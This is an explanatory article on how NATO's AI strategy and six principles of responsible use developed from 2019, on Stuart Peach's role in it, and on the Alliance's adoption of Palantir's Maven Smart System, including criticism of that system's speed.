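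AI could help allies analyse intelligence or respond to cyber attacks faster, but Hill also worried that some might see the faster pace as a way to bypass the Council's political control and its rule of consensus. Peach wanted both speed and consensus. In September 2019 he asked the chiefs how to make decisions faster, and in a podcast after he left office he called NATO's need for unanimity a strength, according to RUSI's *Lord Peach*. He may have been right that unanimity makes a strategy stronger, and governments have years to agree one. But 30 governments would probably struggle to agree on each response to a cyber attack that lasts minutes, so they would have to settle in advance what the software may do.

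Hill's essay describes a risk but cites no case in which differences over AI stopped an allied operation. The gap he identified remained in 2026, well after NATO adopted its principles of responsible use. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), a NATO official said the Alliance still needed agreed standards for training and documenting AI models, attributing the intelligence they help produce, and deciding what level of confidence makes a result usable in operations.

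## From the 2019 technology discussions to NATO's AI strategy

NATO agreed on an AI strategy about two years after a day of discussion on new technology. Peach was in office for most of that time, but ministers adopted the strategy almost four months after he left.

### Genval, October 2019

On 1 October 2019 General André Lanata, the head of Allied Command Transformation, hosted the members of the North Atlantic Council and the Military Committee at Genval, near Brussels. They discussed how disruptive technologies would affect the Alliance's security, and Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg spoke. In its notice that day, NATO reported no decision and presented the meeting as a follow-up to the 2018 summit, where leaders had promised to improve intelligence, planning and decision-making.

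The AI under discussion seems to have been mainly software to inform commanders and ambassadors. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Assisted Decision Making* (2019), published the same day, describes using data science and machine learning to help get as much information as possible to decision makers in time. The command was only "beginning to experiment" with such tools.

The Genval meeting was probably the "away day" in Belgium that Peach mentioned to reporters six weeks later. He did not give the exact place or date, but the subject, country and timing fit. Slides from ACT by Banks (2024) also use "NAC/MC away day" for a joint meeting of the Council and the committee. As the committee's chair, Peach presumably attended, though NATO's notice does not name him.

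The same slides are relevant to his forecast that practical use of AI was "quite close". In late 2024 ACT was planning to present a proof of concept at an away day by the end of March 2025, for a tool to help the allies reach better-informed decisions by consensus. That tool, at least, was more than five years away when the two bodies met at Genval.

### The roadmap and the ministers' strategy

In December 2019, at their meeting in London, NATO leaders agreed a roadmap for emerging and disruptive technologies. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), the roadmap named the original seven technology areas, including AI, and was meant to structure NATO's work on them and help the allies consider their implications for deterrence, defence and the development of forces. Allied Command Transformation says it also developed a technology road map, which may be the same document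 or a separate one for its own work.

On the civilian side, Stoltenberg appointed 12 experts from companies and universities in July 2020 to advise NATO on new technology. Their first annual report, in March 2021, recommended measures including an investment bank for promising firms and an agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. David van Weel, the assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, called these "bold ideas" in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence leads NATO’s new strategy for emerging and disruptive tech* (2021).

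Defence ministers had endorsed an overall technology strategy, "Foster and Protect", the month before. It aimed to foster the development and adoption of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and to protect against hostile uses of them and rivals' interference in the allies' research and companies. Van Weel said that AI and data would come first of the seven areas, with a strategy for each by the summer of 2021. He expected the strategies to cover technical standards, export controls and principles of responsible use, and said the main difficulty was keeping "all allies on the same hymn sheet".

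The February decision matters for judging Peach's part because NATO describes the strategy as "underpinned by robust principles of responsible use". Ministers had therefore accepted the need for such principles while he was still in office, although none had yet been published.

At the Brussels summit in June 2021, eleven days before Peach's term ended, NATO leaders agreed to launch the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which works with start-ups and test centres. They also agreed to set up an innovation fund that allies could choose to join. Neither decision was specific to AI, but DIANA later took on a role in testing it.

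The AI strategy missed van Weel's date. In July, after Peach had left office, NATO promised that principles of responsible use would be "at the core" of it. Defence ministers agreed the strategy on 21 October 2021, according to NATO, and endorsed a policy on the use of data at the same meeting.

### What the six principles ask for

The full strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out, so outsiders have to rely on a summary. In it, NATO says it aims to encourage responsible use of AI, speed up its adoption, protect the allies' AI and guard against malicious use by others. The six principles apply to every type of AI application, from payroll software to weapons, and at every stage from development to use.

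Take a tool that scans images from surveillance drones and alerts an analyst when it finds what looks like a military vehicle. The principles would ask roughly the following of it:

- Lawfulness: developers and users must obey national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable". If officers choose targets from the alerts, they still have to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.
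- Responsibility and accountability: people must apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and it must be clear who answers for the outcome. An officer who orders a strike on a bus cannot blame the software.
- Explainability and traceability: the analyst should be able to understand, to an appropriate degree, why the tool raised an alert, and reviewers should be able to trace its sources and methods. This does not require anyone to follow every calculation inside a neural network.
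- Reliability: the tool needs a clearly defined use and testing within that use for as long as it is in service. If its makers tested it on tanks in summer fields, a commander cannot assume that it will find them under snow. Counting refugees with it would be a new use.
- Governability: operators must be able to notice unintended behaviour and stop it. If an update makes the tool report every tractor as a rocket launcher, the headquarters should be able to disconnect it.
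- Bias mitigation: developers must take "proactive steps" to reduce unintended bias in the software and its data. A tool trained on images from one war might treat the pickup trucks of a farming district as militia vehicles. NATO's summary also mentions bias by gender and ethnicity, which would matter more if the tool tracked people.

The commitments on judgment, explanation and the interaction between people and machines depend heavily on the word "appropriate", which qualifies each of them. NATO does not say in the summary how much judgment is appropriate when an analyst has ten seconds to decide. None of the six principles requires a person to approve each action, so the principles alone do not rule out a weapon that selects its own targets.

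### The American model

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted the five principles mentioned in Hill's essay, which an advisory board of outside experts had recommended. Each has a close counterpart in NATO's list. "Equitable" is the least obvious match, but the American text defines it as minimising unintended bias.

The NATO and American principles share much of their wording. Both call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", testing within well-defined uses over a system's whole life, and a way for operators to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. NATO says only that it drew on "Allied approaches" and international work, but the American principles were evidently the main model.

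The Pentagon's and NATO's principles differ most clearly on lawfulness. The Pentagon treated compliance with the law as a starting point for its principles, while NATO made it the first principle on its list. NATO's thirty members did not all have the same legal duties, and the United States has traditionally taken a narrower view than most European allies of how far human rights treaties apply to its forces abroad. The phrase "as applicable" probably made agreement easier, but it left that dispute unresolved. NATO also added "appropriate human-machine interaction" to the governability principle and allowed verification and certification at either NATO or national level.

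### Did Peach lay the groundwork?

There is a reasonable case that Peach contributed to NATO's AI strategy. The chiefs of defence discussed disruptive technologies in January 2019, nine months before Genval. Peach (2019), in *Press Conference*, said that their guidance on "numerous work strands" would go to the Council before the defence ministers met in February. He did not list the strands, but if technology was one of them, the allies' governments had military advice on it early in the process. Peach then publicly supported investment in new technology several times. In May 2021, at his last meeting as chairman, his committee backed the reform agenda that produced DIANA, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Military Committee Enthusiastically Welcomes NATO 2030 Proposals*.

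The concepts agreed under him may also have had some effect. ACT uses the Warfare Development Agenda to put the Warfighting Capstone Concept into practice. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides from NATO headquarters, lists a data programme under that agenda among the Alliance's AI and data policies of 2021, alongside the AI strategy. The capstone concept therefore connects his committee's work with AI policy, but only indirectly, and ACT rather than the chair led the concept's development.

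However, people other than Peach took every documented step towards the strategy. Lanata hosted the Genval meeting, leaders agreed the roadmap, Stoltenberg appointed the experts, van Weel explained the plans to the press, and defence ministers made the decisions in February and October 2021. Peach is not known to have set out any of the strategy's six principles in public, even when a reporter asked him about ethics. The wording of the principles seems to come more from the Pentagon than from anyone in Brussels.

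The Military Committee's own advice is harder to establish. Neither NATO's summary of the strategy nor its official timeline mentions the committee. This is weak evidence that the committee's role was minor, since such a timeline records decisions and leaves out the advice behind them. The Council is supposed to hear from the committee before deciding, so the committee probably gave some advice on the AI strategy. Van Weel expected to finish the strategy by the summer, so the committee may have begun work on its advice under Peach and completed it under his successor, the Dutch admiral Rob Bauer.

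Peach helped make new technology a regular subject for the chiefs of defence, alongside several people with more direct responsibility for it. On balance, saying that he "laid the groundwork" for the AI strategy is too strong if it means that he shaped it. The strategy would probably have looked much the same under another chair, since the staff, the roadmap and the American model would still have been there.

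### Are the principles binding?

The principles are a political commitment. In the summary, NATO says that the allies and NATO "commit to ensuring" that their AI follows the principles, but that these do not affect or replace existing obligations. It calls them a "baseline" for the allies, some of which already had their own. It does not mention a court, an inspection or a penalty. An ally that ignored the bias principle would embarrass itself and might lose the trust of other members, whereas one that broke the law of armed conflict would violate rules that bound it before 2021.

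NATO committed to carrying out risk or impact assessments before deploying its own AI. Allies can check their national systems themselves, so a defence ministry may certify its own software. That is normal in an alliance of sovereign states, but it gives other allies little independent assurance about tools they did not build.

In October 2022 defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. NATO describes the board as a forum for the allies and the focal point of its efforts to govern AI responsibly, a role well short of a regulator's. The board's first big task was to develop a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that their AI projects complied with international law and NATO's values. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the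 end of 2023 as the deadline.

NATO's system for checking AI applications was still incomplete in July 2024, when leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in Washington. In the strategy, NATO wrote that allied testing facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles, and that NATO had to learn more about which testers and laboratories were available. The Pentagon was further along with practical guidance. According to Breaking Defense, it had published a toolkit for managers of AI programmes in late 2023 and was producing versions for others, including foreign allies.

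The revision left the six principles unchanged. The main change was the attention to generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound, and which NATO wanted to use "as soon as possible" where applicable. NATO also planned to add measurable steps on AI to its defence planning process and to build a testing network on DIANA's centres. New worries included disinformation, AI's energy use, a possible shortage of good public data for training, and accountability when people and machines work as a team. NATO again published only a summary with few details, as Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted.

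### Maven

NATO's most visible use of AI since then is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the American target-recognition programme, but does much more. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025) lists its uses as combining intelligence, targeting, following events on the battlefield, planning and speeding up decisions. NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the command under SACEUR. It took six months from the statement of requirements, and NCIA, NATO's communications agency, called it one of the fastest purchases in NATO's history.

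In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander of Joint Force Command Norfolk, told Janes (2026) that Maven was already in use at SACEUR's headquarters and at Brunssum in the Netherlands, and would reach his own headquarters in April or May. In 2019 Defense Daily had mistaken Joint Force Command Norfolk for NATO's centre of AI work. Morley was modest about progress, saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

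On 22 June 2026 Maven achieved what NATO calls full technical operational capability, meaning it met all of the command's requirements. It also has full security accreditation for NATO's classified network and can run AI models from several companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The word "technical" matters because NATO was still extending the system to more of the command's headquarters. Even so, NATO had clearly moved beyond workshops by then. Staff had built and deployed more than 50 applications on the system during 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026).

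Critics object to both the speed of the software and its supplier. Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a digest of a Dutch broadcaster's report, cites the academic Jessica Dorsey, who finds the system's speed worrying. Her example is the American and Israeli attack on Iran, in which American forces used Maven on a large scale and the attackers hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every 70 seconds. The figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams can work in parallel and prepare lists in advance, and it comes from a national campaign, not a NATO one. But it raises the question of what "appropriate levels of judgment and care" means at that pace. The article also reports that Amnesty International has linked Palantir's work for Israel and for the American immigration service to human rights violations.

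NATO's public answer deals mostly with dependence on an American company. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who runs the Maven task force, said that NATO owns the system and keeps its own data "on NATO servers in NATO data centres" (quoted by Rozouvan). In October 2026 Palantir went further and said that neither it nor the US government could switch NATO's system off (Seyfferth 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). These replies do not address Dorsey's point, and neither does the security accreditation, which concerns whether the system can safely handle secrets. NATO mentioned neither the six principles nor the review board when it announced the purchase in 2025 or the milestone in 2026. It may well have assessed Maven against the principles, but outsiders cannot tell from the two announcements.

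The allies remain divided about the software, and each is making its own choice, much as Peach said of procurement in 2019. The German armed forces do not use it, according to Seyfferth, and the Netherlands was still evaluating it in mid-2026. Poland, by contrast, signed a contract for its own Maven system in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, put the contract's value at $300 million.

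The current chair of the Military Committee, Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, talks about AI more readily than Peach did. On a visit to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, where the committee discussed military uses of AI in decision-making, he called it paramount to use advanced technologies "like AI", according to the centre. Opening the chiefs' meeting in May 2026, a month before Maven reached its milestone, he said that the ability to understand, decide and act faster increasingly shapes the outcome of wars, but that the task was "not simply to move faster, but to make better decisions" (NATO).
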